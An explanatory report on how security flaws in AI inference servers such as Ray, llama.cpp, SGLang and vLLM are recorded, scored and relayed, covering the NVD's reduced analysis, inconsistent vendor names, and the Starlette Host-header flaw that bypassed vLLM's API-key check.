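Anyscale's position is better than its critics tend to admit. Plenty of useful software runs whatever its users send it, so access to it has to be controlled somehow. If the maker states plainly that operators must restrict access through the network, an operator who doesn't has made a deployment mistake that no new version will correct. A CVE record for every such mistake would fill scanner reports with critical alerts that nobody can clear, and a team that learns to dismiss one Ray alert may dismiss the next, which could be CVE-2025-62593. The withdrawn record would have made this worse by giving operators of Ray 2.52.0 a second critical alert about the same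 missing login, even though that was the first version that let them fix it.

The finders reply that operators follow examples and defaults rather than security pages. Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes encouraged users to open the dashboard to every network interface, which is hard to reconcile with "a strictly controlled network environment". The industry experts it spoke to didn't know the job interface existed. Without a CVE number, the warning reaches only those who read the documentation. Attackers can exploit an open interface whether or not its maker calls it a feature.

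The CVE Program expanded its rules on this point in August 2026, and the current version supports both sides. Numbering authorities should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker in directly, but they may decline if the default is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". If they can't decide after a real effort, they should assign a number so that people can identify and discuss the issue. The rules don't apply to older records, but they are a fair test of the argument. Ray's default isn't "consistently" well-documented, because of the Kubernetes guide, and Oligo's conversations suggest that it isn't "widely-known" either.

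So the finders have the better case for a record, and Anyscale has a good case against treating it like any other vulnerability scored 9.8. The "disputed" tag could satisfy both sides if tools displayed it. The CVE Program's rules require its members to show the tag and the explanation, but a scanner company that isn't a member can drop the record. Beardsley points out that disputed records are few enough for one person to study a year's worth in a few days. An operator can also ask the scanner's maker whether it hides disputed records.

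Companies that package Ray can also enforce the boundary themselves. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 applies network isolation and access control to Ray clusters by default, so customers get the controlled network Ray needs even if they don't know it needs one.

### A memory flaw behind a warning

The inference program llama.cpp has an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server that lets one machine hand part of a model's calculations to another. Like older versions of Ray, it has no login.

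The llama.cpp project is blunter about this than Anyscale was. Its documentation, quoted in Faisal (2026), *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, calls the component a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure" and warns operators never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment.

On 26 November 2026 VulnCheck published CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in this component found by Min P. Hong of SEWORKS. In one unusual case the server doesn't check where it is about to write, so a request can overwrite memory unrelated to the calculation. An attacker can use this to crash the server or run code on it. Its severity score is 9.8. The maintainers had released the fixed build, b12658, two days earlier, and Faisal reports no known attacks or public attack code.

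Anyscale's reasoning about Ray doesn't apply to the memory flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server. Anyone who can reach Ray's job interface is already allowed to run any program, so a mistake in the interface gives them little more. The RPC server is supposed to let clients only store numbers and calculate with them, but the flaw lets them take control of the machine. The CVE rules give "an increase in access for an attacker" as an example of what makes a defect a vulnerability, so this flaw is one, even though the project clearly warned people to keep strangers out.

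The two issues also have different remedies. CVE-2026-137567 affects builds b11450 to b12657, so a scanner can match it by build number and an operator can resolve it by upgrading. Operators need to track the RPC server's missing login separately, because b12658 still accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it.

The warning also gives less protection than it seems to. An operator who keeps the RPC server on a company network has arguably followed it, but a break-in elsewhere on that network can expose the port, as with SGLang. People who run llama.cpp on one computer and have never started the RPC server aren't affected.

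llama.cpp's maintainers haven't used the warning as a reason to leave such flaws alone. In the spring they fixed a memory flaw in the same component, CVE-2026-34159, in build b8492. Tenable's *CVE-2026-34159* links to the project's own advisory. GitHub issued the CVE record on 1 April, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) relayed it in Spain the same day.

The next warning took much longer to appear. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) covers another memory flaw in the RPC server, fixed in build b8585. VulnCheck published that record on 21 August, at least 81 days after the fix, since Tokarev and Itach had tested a later build, b9445, on 1 June.

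By Faisal's account, CVE-2026-137567 was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks, and at least the fifth in 2026. At that rate, an operator who doesn't need to split a model across machines is better off leaving the server off than trying to keep up with its fixes.

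## The US National Vulnerability Database stops analysing every entry

A scanner can report a flaw in llama.cpp or vLLM only if it has machine-readable data on which product and versions the flaw affects. Many commercial scanners get that data from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD analysts previously aimed to examine every CVE record, but on 15 April 2026 NIST announced that they would examine only the most important ones. Its published criteria don't mention AI software.

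### How a scanner turns a record into an alert

NVD analysts identify each affected product by a CPE name (Common Platform Enumeration). The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-41523 is a simple example. It let a malicious model run code on servers that use Python's optimized mode, and version 0.22.0 fixes it. The NVD entry has this CPE name, with a range of "up to (excluding) 0.22.0":

`cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

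The number 2.3 is the version of the naming format, and "a" stands for application. The vendor, product and version come next, where an asterisk means "any". The other fields cover details such as language and hardware.

Suppose a scanner examines a machine with vLLM 0.21.0:

1. It reads the installed package's name and version, `vllm` and 0.21.0.
2. It looks up the CPE vendor and product for that package. Python packages don't include a CPE vendor name, so the scanner's maker has to supply one.
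3. It searches its copy of the NVD data for that vendor and product.
4. It compares versions. Because 0.21.0 is lower than 0.22.0, it raises an alert.

If the vendor name is wrong at step 2, or the record has no CPE name at step 3, the scanner finds nothing and reports no error, so the operator sees a clean result.

Red Hat later added CPE names such as `cpe:/a:redhat:ai_inference_server:3.2::el9` for its own products to the same record. A scanner that identifies vLLM only as `vllm:vllm` could miss a copy inside Red Hat's product.

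### One server, three vendor names

SGLang has no settled vendor name. NVD analysts file it under `lmsys`, after LMSYS, the research group where the project began. VulDB used `sgl-project`, the name of the project's GitHub account, when it issued CVE-2026-10775. CERT/CC lists "SGLang" as both vendor and product, for example in its record for CVE-2026-15978.

In June 2026 the tracking site stack.watch listed one SGLang flaw for the year under "Sgl Project", the minor CVE-2026-10775. By then CERT/CC had published seven, several with scores above 9. Anyone subscribed to e-mails about that product name could have heard about the minor flaw and none of the serious ones. The site warns that flaws may appear under a different name.

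The records still list the flaw under different vendor names. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-10775* (2026), a copy of the NVD entry, lists it under `lmsys:sglang`, where a scanner that uses NVD data would find it alongside the others. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-10775 (GCVE-0-2026-10775)*, a copy of the original CVE record, lists it under `sgl-project:sglang`. By 18 November, vuln.today listed 39 CVE records for SGLang, including 18 published since 11 September.

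Even with the right name, the version can be wrong. *CVE-2026-7301* (2026), a page from Exploit Intel, shows three descriptions of one critical flaw from May:

| Vendor or registry | Product | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang | SGLang | 5.10 |
| lmsys | sglang | 0.5.10 |
| PyPI, the Python package registry | sglang | 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 |

SGLang has never released a version 5.10, so the first line matches no real server. CERT/CC presumably meant 0.5.10. The NVD analysts corrected the number but listed only that one version, so a scanner using their data would not flag a server running 0.5.9. The package data covers 0.5.9, but none of the three covers 0.5.13, which came out in June and which Snyk still listed as vulnerable.

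### Why NIST cut back

The analysts add a severity score, the type of weakness, tags for the reference links and the CPE names to CVE records, which NIST calls enrichment. NIST (2026) attributes the change to the volume of CVE submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. However, 48,171 new records came out that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

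The number of CVE records has since risen much faster than forecasters expected. The highest forecast in Infosecurity Magazine's report on the April change was about 70,000 records for 2026. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that there were already more than 67,000 by 18 September, and CVEForecast.org was projecting 96,000 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts the total above 100,000 by 18 November, roughly 33,000 more than two months earlier and more than twice the figure for all of 2025.

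The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the start of the backlog to February 2024, when NIST let its contract for analysts lapse, so volume doesn't explain how it began. NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. CISA had also stopped funding the NVD, after paying nearly $3.8 million, about half the database's budget, in the 2023 financial year.

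NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. Meeting that deadline would have required analysing about 6,200 records a month, but the analysts never managed more than 5,000 a month through the end of 2025. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST told the inspectors that it had no strategic plan for the database.

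Better management could have prevented much of the backlog, but NIST would still have had to change its methods this year. The inspectors estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300 records a month, or 63,600 a year. That would have been enough for everything published in 2025 but far too few for 2026.

### What the analysts still do

Since 15 April, NIST has prioritized three groups of flaws. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* gives the full criteria:

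- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, the list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in critical software as defined by Executive Order 14028, such as operating systems, container environments, web browsers, and security and network tools

The executive order's categories don't include programs that serve AI models, but a library can qualify if one of the listed kinds of software needs it to operate.

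NIST still adds all other CVE records to the database but marks them "Not Scheduled". Users can request enrichment by e-mail, and NIST will schedule it "as resources allow". According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, the same records have the status "Deferred" in the API, so a team that searches the API data for "Not Scheduled" will find nothing.

NIST also moved its backlog, all unenriched records published before 1 March 2026, into this category. It may return to some of them later. The backlog contained no flaws from the KEV catalog because NIST had always processed those first. However, the inspectors found that analysts took more than one working day to process 34% of the KEV flaws.

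In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026), jericho.blog tracked the category as it shrank from 123,755 records on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST probably moved them to another category, "Modified After Enrichment". It had announced that it would move records there in batches if they had changed since analysts enriched them. Three of the drops that jericho.blog recorded were between 18,800 and 20,000 records, which fits a transfer in batches. The April figure therefore overstated how many flaws had never been analysed.

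NIST has also mostly stopped adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. Operators probably lose little. When the inspectors had pairs of their own specialists score 69 flaws, the two agreed on every answer for only eight. However, Bos (2026) points out in *Two Months In* that FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, requires providers to use NIST's score.

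CPE names are harder to replace. Minimus' *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management*, citing a public scorecard, reports that numbering authorities supply severity scores for about 89% of new records but CPE names for only about 16%. CISA's own enrichment program stopped creating CPE names in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source.

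### Do inference servers disappear?

Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment* warns of "significant visibility gaps" for teams that rely only on the NVD. Going by the new criteria, inference servers ought to be among the gaps. But analysts have continued to add CPE names to most of the vLLM and SGLang records in this sample, all published after the change:

| Flaw | Published (2026) | CPE name | Name added |
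|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5760, SGLang | 20 April | None in secualive.jp's copy | |
| CVE-2026-7301, SGLang | 18 May | `lmsys:sglang`, 0.5.10 only | By 19 May |
| CVE-2026-4944, vLLM | 28 May | None, "Deferred" | |
| CVE-2026-10775, SGLang | 3 June | `lmsys:sglang` | By 10 June |
| CVE-2026-41523, vLLM | 22 June | `vllm:vllm` | 24 June |
| CVE-2026-15971, SGLang | 30 July | `lmsys:sglang` | By 4 August |
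| CVE-2026-15976, SGLang | 30 July | `lmsys:sglang` | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-15978, SGLang | 30 July | `lmsys:sglang` | By 4 August |

Six of the eight records have a CPE name, and at least five got it within a week. The vLLM record got its name in less than 42 hours. The "by" dates show when each record last changed, so some names may have been added sooner. The August dates come from INCIBE. Its page for CVE-2026-15971 matches the "Analyzed" status that the scanner company Intruder shows for that flaw.

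Of the two records without a name, CVE-2026-4944 matters less because it almost certainly duplicates an earlier record. The SGLang flaw from April is more worrying because its score is 9.8, but secualive.jp's copy of that record is dated 21 April, and NVD analysts may have added a name since.

Gooding (2026) reports in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* that MITRE has admitted most of its own recent records have the wrong publication time. That shouldn't affect this sample, because other numbering authorities issued all eight records.

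NIST may be treating vLLM and SGLang as software that the federal government uses. Outsiders can't check because, as jericho.blog complains, NIST hasn't released a list of the products it will cover. The operator of a less common server can't tell in advance whether analysts will name it.

These records did better than average. Bos counted 13,441 CVE records published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST selected 8,342 for enrichment, and by the time of the count 6,755 of those had a CPE name, or about half of all records published. The median wait for analysis was nearly six days in April and under two in June, but these figures understate the delay because they leave out records still waiting. The company that published Bos's analysis also sells replacement data.

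The sample stops in July, before the autumn surge. If NIST still selects about 62% of new records, as it did in the spring, its analysts would receive around 10,000 a month at the recent volume, twice their highest monthly total up to the end of 2025. NIST hopes to automate more of the work, and *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) describes its call for ideas, which closed on 13 October. Until there are newer figures, operators can't assume that an SGLang flaw published in October got a name as quickly as one published in July.

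### What the other databases match on

The GitHub Advisory Database avoids the vendor problem by identifying software by its package registry name, such as `sglang` for the SGLang Python package. But someone at GitHub has to review each imported record first, and that can take longer than NVD's analysis.

GitHub listed CVE-2026-7301 on 18 May 2026 and reviewed it on 29 May. Dependabot sent no alerts about the flaw until the review linked it to a package and a range of versions. The NVD entry had its CPE name by 19 May, ten days before GitHub's review, but that helped only operators who ran exactly version 0.5.10.

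Google's OSV also supports package names, but not every entry has one. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-15978 ties the flaw to SGLang's GitHub repository, with 0.5.15 as the last affected version. A tool can use that entry if it has the commit a server was built from, but may find no match if it has only a Python package name. The entry's list of affected versions also begins with releases labelled "gateway", which seem to belong to a separate component in the same repository.

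This gap appears to be common. On vuln.today's page, the three SGLang flaws from May have a label for the Python registry, but none of the 24 published since mid-July do. Probably nobody has linked the later flaws to the package yet.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs its own vulnerability database, which gives flaws a second number. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) lists one of the July SGLang flaws as EUVD-2026-51264, but the product name on that page comes from the NVD. For SGLang's operators, the EU number is mostly another alias to track, though it would matter more if the US system stopped.

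CIRCL in Luxembourg launched GCVE in April 2025 as a decentralized system that lets organizations issue identifiers without going through the CVE Program. For existing CVE records, GCVE puts a new prefix on the old number. CIRCL's pages reproduce records from several sources, so readers can easily see that one uses the name `lmsys` and another `sgl-project`, but the pages don't show which name a scanner should use.

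Commercial vendors write their own data. Tenable says the NVD cutback doesn't affect its scanner because it develops its checks independently. Tenable has a commercial interest in saying so, but paid data can be better. Snyk, for example, covered SGLang 0.5.13, which the package data on Exploit Intel's page left out. Customers generally can't tell how complete a commercial database is until they find something missing from it.

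In the inspectors' survey, 75% of the professionals who responded said they relied on the NVD less than before the backlog, though 80% agreed that it offers data they can't get elsewhere. The inspectors surveyed people who had signed an open letter criticizing NIST, so the 75% figure is probably too high for the profession as a whole.

An operator can test a scanner by running it on a machine with SGLang 0.5.9. If the scanner doesn't report CVE-2026-7301, it is probably using the NVD entry alone or has the wrong vendor name. A second tool that matches by package name would catch the flaw, but neither tool will find flaws in a container image it can't inspect.

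### Who pays for the CVE numbers

All these databases draw on the CVE Program, which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government money. That money nearly ran out in April 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that MITRE warned its contract was about to end and that it would add no new CVE records after 16 April, although existing records would stay online.

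At the last minute, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, to 16 March 2026, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later said that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration. That is hard to reconcile with what MITRE said at the time, when it thanked CISA for finding "incremental funding" to keep the program going.

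The scare prompted several attempts to reduce dependence on one government. A member of the program's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. CIRCL launched GCVE at about the same time, and VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

The CVE program now looks financially secure. In January 2026 its board was told to expect "no funding cliff in March", and CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that the money is now a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation, said the program used to compete for leftover money.

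But the contract is secret even from the board, and MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see it. Outsiders therefore can't check how long the money lasts or what MITRE has promised in return. Some members of Congress want a firmer basis for the program. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make the program harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

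With funding apparently settled, CISA has turned to the quality of CVE records. Its framework of 22 September covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and record content. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, reports that experts see the growing volume as the main reason for the framework. It suggests ways to measure quality, such as how often records need correcting, but sets no targets or deadlines. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that experts also criticized the framework for not addressing software identifiers. A future SGLang record could therefore meet CISA's eventual standard and still use a vendor name that scanners don't recognize.

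## The Starlette Host-header flaw: how national alert services passed it on

An accurate alert is little use to an operator who doesn't recognise the product it names. A flaw in Starlette, a Python component that handles web requests, became public in May 2026. Few people who run AI servers have chosen to install Starlette. It comes with FastAPI, a popular framework for building web services, which in turn comes with vLLM, LiteLLM (a gateway that gives applications one address for many models) and much other AI software. Alert services in at least eight countries published notices about the flaw, but most of the notices either named only Starlette or came weeks later.

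### How the login check read the wrong address

A request to a web server includes a path, which identifies the function the sender wants, and a Host header, which names the site. Starlette used the path to choose which function would answer. Separately, it joined the Host header and the path to rebuild the full web address for other parts of the program to read. It didn't check that the header held a valid host name, so a malformed header could shift where the path seemed to begin and give the rebuilt address a different path from the actual request.

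vLLM's login check read the rebuilt address. According to the project's advisory, which CIRCL's *vLLM* (2026) reproduces, the check asks for an API key only on certain paths. An attacker who made the address appear to have some other path got through without a key, and Starlette still sent the request to the protected function. Strangers could then use the model for free. The flaw made no difference to operators who hadn't set a key, since their servers already answered anyone.

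### 106 days from report to fix

According to X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026), the German security company noticed the flaw on 27 January and reported it to Starlette on 4 February. The project replied the next day and proposed a patch on 1 March. It released the patch in Starlette 1.0.1 on 21 May, 81 days after proposing it and 106 days after the report. X41 published its own advisory, with demonstration code, a day later.

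X41 found the flaw while auditing vLLM, not Starlette itself. The audit was a project of OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) credits a senior specialist with finding the flaw by manual analysis. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos missed it while finding more than 10,000 other flaws. The finders, quoted by InfoQ, explain that no single file contains the mistake. Starlette, the login check and the program that receives the request each behave correctly in isolation.

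X41 then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in several popular open-source projects. In some of them, skipping the check could let an attacker run code on the server. nic-lovin also found the flaw and, in *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, describes reporting it in February. Starlette's advisory credits a third finder.

SecWest's *BadHost*, a briefing on the flaw, criticises the project for leaving a proposed patch unreleased for nearly three months and then releasing it quietly. Marcelo Trylesinski gives the maintainers' side in *CVE-2026-48710*. They have full-time jobs and maintain Starlette in their free time, yet X41's first message set a deadline of about a month and offered a call within days. X41 dropped the deadline when the maintainers objected. Near the end, X41 suggested publishing the advisory before a patch was available, which Trylesinski calls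 "horrible practice".

That is too strong as a general rule. CERT/CC published SGLang's flaws without a patch because the maintainers never answered, and operators would otherwise have heard nothing. Starlette's maintainers had answered within a day and proposed a fix within 25 days, so the case for waiting was stronger. Still, 106 days is longer than both common deadlines, and operators could have protected themselves without a patch by putting a suitable proxy in front of the server.

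### Two records with very different scores

Trylesinski argues that the vulnerability came from applications, because Starlette never recommended basing a login check on the rebuilt address. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* largely agrees and rates the flaw Moderate. OSTIF calls the situation a "responsibility gap" because, if Starlette hadn't changed, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves. Starlette and vLLM both made changes, and each got its own CVE number.

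| | Starlette | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-48710 | CVE-2026-48746 |
| Project's advisory | 21 May 2026 | 2 June |
| CVE record | 26 May | 22 June |
| GitHub's review, after which Dependabot can send alerts | 4 June | 16 June |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Fixed version | 1.0.1 | 0.22.0 |

Both flaws are equally easy to exploit, which adds 3.89 to each score, so the scores differ only because of impact. For Starlette, GitHub's record lists a small loss of confidentiality and integrity, which adds 2.51. For vLLM, it lists a serious loss of confidentiality and availability, which adds 5.18.

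X41 scored the Starlette flaw with the newer CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the faulty component separately from harm to the systems around it. X41 rated the harm to Starlette itself as "none" and the harm to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems as "high", for a score of 7. Separate ratings describe a flaw in a shared library more accurately than a single one does. As with the Llama Stack flaw, a team that patches flaws scored 7 or higher would act on one score but not the other. If the team ran vLLM and relied on GitHub's score of 6.5, it had no reason to hurry until vLLM published its own advisory on 2 June, 11 days after X41 published its demonstration code.

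Tools that wait for a CVE record took longer still. According to Lutra Security's *vLLM* (2026), GitHub reserved vLLM's CVE number on 22 May but published the record a month later, 20 days after the advisory. The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect in August, allow 72 hours. The Python community's database was quick this time. OSV's *BadHost* (2026) shows that the database listed the Starlette flaw on 22 May, four days before the CVE record and 13 days before GitHub's review.

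The number of identifiers kept growing. Vulners' *vLLM* (2026) lists the European number EUVD-2026-38401 for the vLLM flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-43329* (2026) lists the Russian number BDU:2026-07402 for the Starlette flaw, along with several identifiers from Linux distributions.

Having two records also confused at least one specialist. On 24 June somebody at Red Hat opened a ticket about vLLM's CVE number for the Starlette package in EPEL, a collection of extra software for Red Hat's operating system. The volunteer in charge closed it 67 minutes later. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48746 python-starlette* (2026) records the explanation that vLLM isn't in the collection and "there is no documented bug in Starlette". Starlette had documented the bug and released a fix more than a month earlier. The mistake is understandable, because vLLM's advisory blames Starlette's trust in the web server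 but doesn't give Starlette's CVE number. It may have done no harm if somebody handled Starlette's CVE separately.

Operators needed further updates after Starlette 1.0.1. Two days after releasing it, the project announced two more flaws, both fixed in 1.1.0. CVE-2026-54282 followed a month later. In that flaw, an attacker manipulates the same address-rebuilding code through the path instead of the header. CIRCL's *Starlette* (2026) lists 1.3.0 as the fixed version.

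### Finding a component nobody chose

When an operator installs vLLM as a Python package, the installer also fetches FastAPI and Starlette. Starlette is a transitive dependency, so it does not appear in the operator's own list of requirements.

Starlette does appear in a lockfile, which a packaging tool generates to record the exact version of every package in a project, including those installed only because another package needs them. An engineer can search that file for `starlette` and compare the version with 1.0.1. Later installations use the same recorded versions, so an operator who never regenerates the lockfile will keep reinstalling the vulnerable version.

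A software bill of materials (SBOM) does the same job for a finished product. It is a machine-readable inventory, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format, that can include operating-system libraries as well as Python packages. For a container image, the operator either gets an SBOM from the supplier or generates one by running a tool on the image. OSTIF warns that listing the Python packages on the host machine isn't enough, because AI tools often bundle their own copy of Starlette inside an image.

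An inventory shows that Starlette is present, but not whether an attacker can use the flaw. For example, Red Hat's assessment covers an image for training models that contains Starlette only because a tool for recording results depends on it. The image doesn't answer web requests. Red Hat Satellite, a product for managing Linux machines, also contains Starlette, but its services don't use this kind of login check and sit behind proxies. Red Hat rates the flaw Low in both.

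Version numbers can also be misleading. Debian copied the repair into the older versions it distributes, and its *DSA-6302-1* lists fixed packages numbered 0.26.1 and 0.46.1. A scanner will raise a false alarm if it compares those numbers with 1.0.1 instead of reading Debian's own data.

Operators who get Starlette inside another product have to wait for that product's supplier to release a fix. GCVE's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026) lists Red Hat's repaired builds, whose numbers again convert to dates, from the end of May to 31 August. AI Inference Server 3.3, the product that contains vLLM, got its repaired build on 25 June, 35 days after Starlette's release. The Linux distribution Mageia took 80 days, according to its *Updated python-starlette package fixes security vulnerabilities* (2026).

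### Why a proxy blocked the attack

Many companies put a reverse proxy in front of their web services, a separate program such as nginx that receives each request and forwards it to the server. The internet standard for web requests defines which characters a Host header may contain, and a proxy that enforces the standard rejects the malformed header before it reaches vLLM. According to vLLM's advisory, servers behind such a proxy are not affected. OSTIF found that nginx, Apache and Cloudflare all rejected the demonstration attack with their default settings.

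Starlette's advisory is more cautious, adding that the application must not trust a host name that the sender can supply in another header, as some proxy setups allow. OSTIF also recommends testing any front end that uses HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, before relying on it.

The servers without a proxy are often the ones that get the least attention. SecWest notes that people commonly run these programs directly on laboratory networks and workstations, without the protection a public website would have. An operator who considers such a server internal might also skip the update.

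### What the alert services published

The table counts days from 21 May for Starlette and from 2 June for vLLM.

| Country | Flaw | Date (2026) | Days after advisory | Language | Measures besides updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Starlette | 26 May | 5 | English, awaiting translation | None |
| Belgium | Starlette | 28 May | 7 | English | Proxy, code changes, monitoring |
| France (academic network) | Starlette | 28 May | 7 | English | Copies the advisory's remarks on proxies |
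| Netherlands | Starlette | 29 May | 8 | Dutch | Proxy, or keep the server off the internet |
| Germany | vLLM | By 17 June | 15 at most | German | None in a published summary |
| Spain | vLLM | 22 June | 20 | English, awaiting translation | None |
| Croatia | vLLM | 22 June | 20 | English with Croatian labels | None |
| Japan | vLLM | 26 June | 24 | Japanese | Refers readers to the vendor |
| Uganda, first notice | vLLM | 22 June or later | At least 20 | English | Firewall or VPN, proxy, log monitoring |
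| Uganda, second notice | vLLM | Undated | Unknown | English | Proxy, firewall, new API keys |

None of these notices appears to include figures on exposed servers in its own country or to involve direct contact with operators. The dates given for the Spanish and Croatian notices match the CVE records, so the pages may have appeared later.

The four May notices were prompt, but a vLLM operator would probably have recognised only one as relevant. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) names vLLM and LiteLLM as affected. NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in Starlette* (2026), from the Dutch national centre, mentions FastAPI but no AI product. It is the only one to make the useful point that users of a product containing Starlette may depend on their supplier for the update. It also gives the flaw a high priority despite its CVSS score of 6.5.

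Publicity seems to have prompted the written notices. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026), a record that software builds from public data feeds, dates from 23 May, six days before the Dutch advisory. The CVE record and OSTIF's *Disclosing the BADHOST Vulnerability in Starlette* (2026) appeared between the two, on 26 May. The Belgian and Dutch notices both link to badhost.org, a site X41 had set up with two other companies, which has a logo and an online scanner. Trylesinski disliked the branding. It drew hostile press attention to unpaid maintainers, which is a fair complaint, but it probably also got the warning to more operators than a GitHub advisory rated Moderate would have.

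The Belgian notice has the most practical advice. It suggests closer monitoring, explains how to report a break-in and says that an update doesn't undo an earlier compromise. But it presents rebuilding containers as an alternative to the other measures, while OSTIF's text, which it follows closely, makes rebuilding part of installing the update. An operator who updated Starlette on the host and left the old container running would still be vulnerable.

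The notice also recommends only version 1.0.1, although 1.1.0 was already out. The academic network's bulletin, CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN556* (2026), does better, copying all three of Starlette's May advisories and recommending 1.1.0.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covered the vLLM flaw within a day of GitHub's review. OffSeq's *vllm*, a machine-written summary of the BSI notice from 17 June, lists versions up to and including 0.22.0 as affected and adds that no official fix is available. Both statements are wrong because version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw. The first error could have come from the BSI notice or the summary.

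An earlier BSI notice, dated 11 June and reproduced in CIRCL's *vllm* (2026), links to six vLLM advisories published the same day and covers the possible effects of all six in one sentence. It names no fixed version, and its machine-readable part contains only one CVE number and no version range, so a program can't use it to tell a patched server from a vulnerable one.

Among the entries with a firm date, Japan's came last, but it had the best data of the translated entries. Secualive's *vLLMにおけるHTTP リクエストスマグリングに関する脆弱性* (2026), a copy of the entry in the national database JVN, explains the flaw in Japanese and gives the correct range of affected vLLM versions, from 0.3.0 up to but not including 0.22.0. It doesn't mention proxies. Japan's alert about SGLang in May came eight days after CERT/CC's note.

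### Uganda's two notices

Uganda's national computer emergency team, CERT.UG, published two undated pages on the vLLM flaw. One of them, *vLLM*, quotes an EPSS score, and EPSS covers only flaws with a published CVE record, so the team almost certainly wrote it on or after 22 June. The page numbers on the site suggest that the other page came later.

The first notice rates the severity as High and applies to "All Vulnerable Versions" without naming any. An operator who read it would know to update but not which version to install. The second, CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass*, lists 0.3.0 to 0.21.x as affected and 0.22.0 as fixed. It also gives the CVSS score of 9.1, raises the severity to Red and states that servers behind nginx are safe.

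Some of the advice is doubtful. The second notice recommends replacing API keys that may have been exposed, but this attack bypasses the key check without revealing the key. The first notice warns that attackers can extract prompts and capture the model's answers, but vLLM's advisory describes only using the API without a key. The advisory's severity score does, however, include a serious loss of confidentiality.

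The first notice also bases its urgency on an EPSS score of 22.93%, whereas vuln.today gave 0.7%. The estimate may have risen between the two readings, or somebody may have copied the percentile instead of the probability. Readers who want to know how likely an attack is should check the current score directly.

### Who reads the notices, and whether they patch

Spain and Croatia mostly republish the English text of the CVE record with local labels around it. This takes little effort and avoids errors from rewriting, but it adds little for an operator who already follows the CVE record. When INCIBE, the Spanish institute, last changed its vLLM page on 22 July, a month after publication, the description was still awaiting translation.

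Copying by hand can also be fast. CERT-Renater, which serves French universities and research institutes, passed on a vLLM advisory within a day in March, as its *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN275* (2026) shows. Its bulletins go out by e-mail, so they reach people who don't check a website. But the heading of its *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN719* (2026), from July, tells vLLM users to upgrade to version 3.7.6, 3.6.22 or 2.11.51, although all vLLM version numbers began with 0 at the time. The heading probably came from a bulletin about another product. To act on the alert, an operator would have had to notice the mistake and read the advisories underneath.

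The Belgian and Dutch services write their own analysis, which takes longer and happens only if someone decides the flaw deserves it. The Dutch notice is public, and its label allows readers to forward it. Germany's entries also come in a machine-readable format, and other databases copy them automatically. None of the notices indicates how many readers run an AI server.

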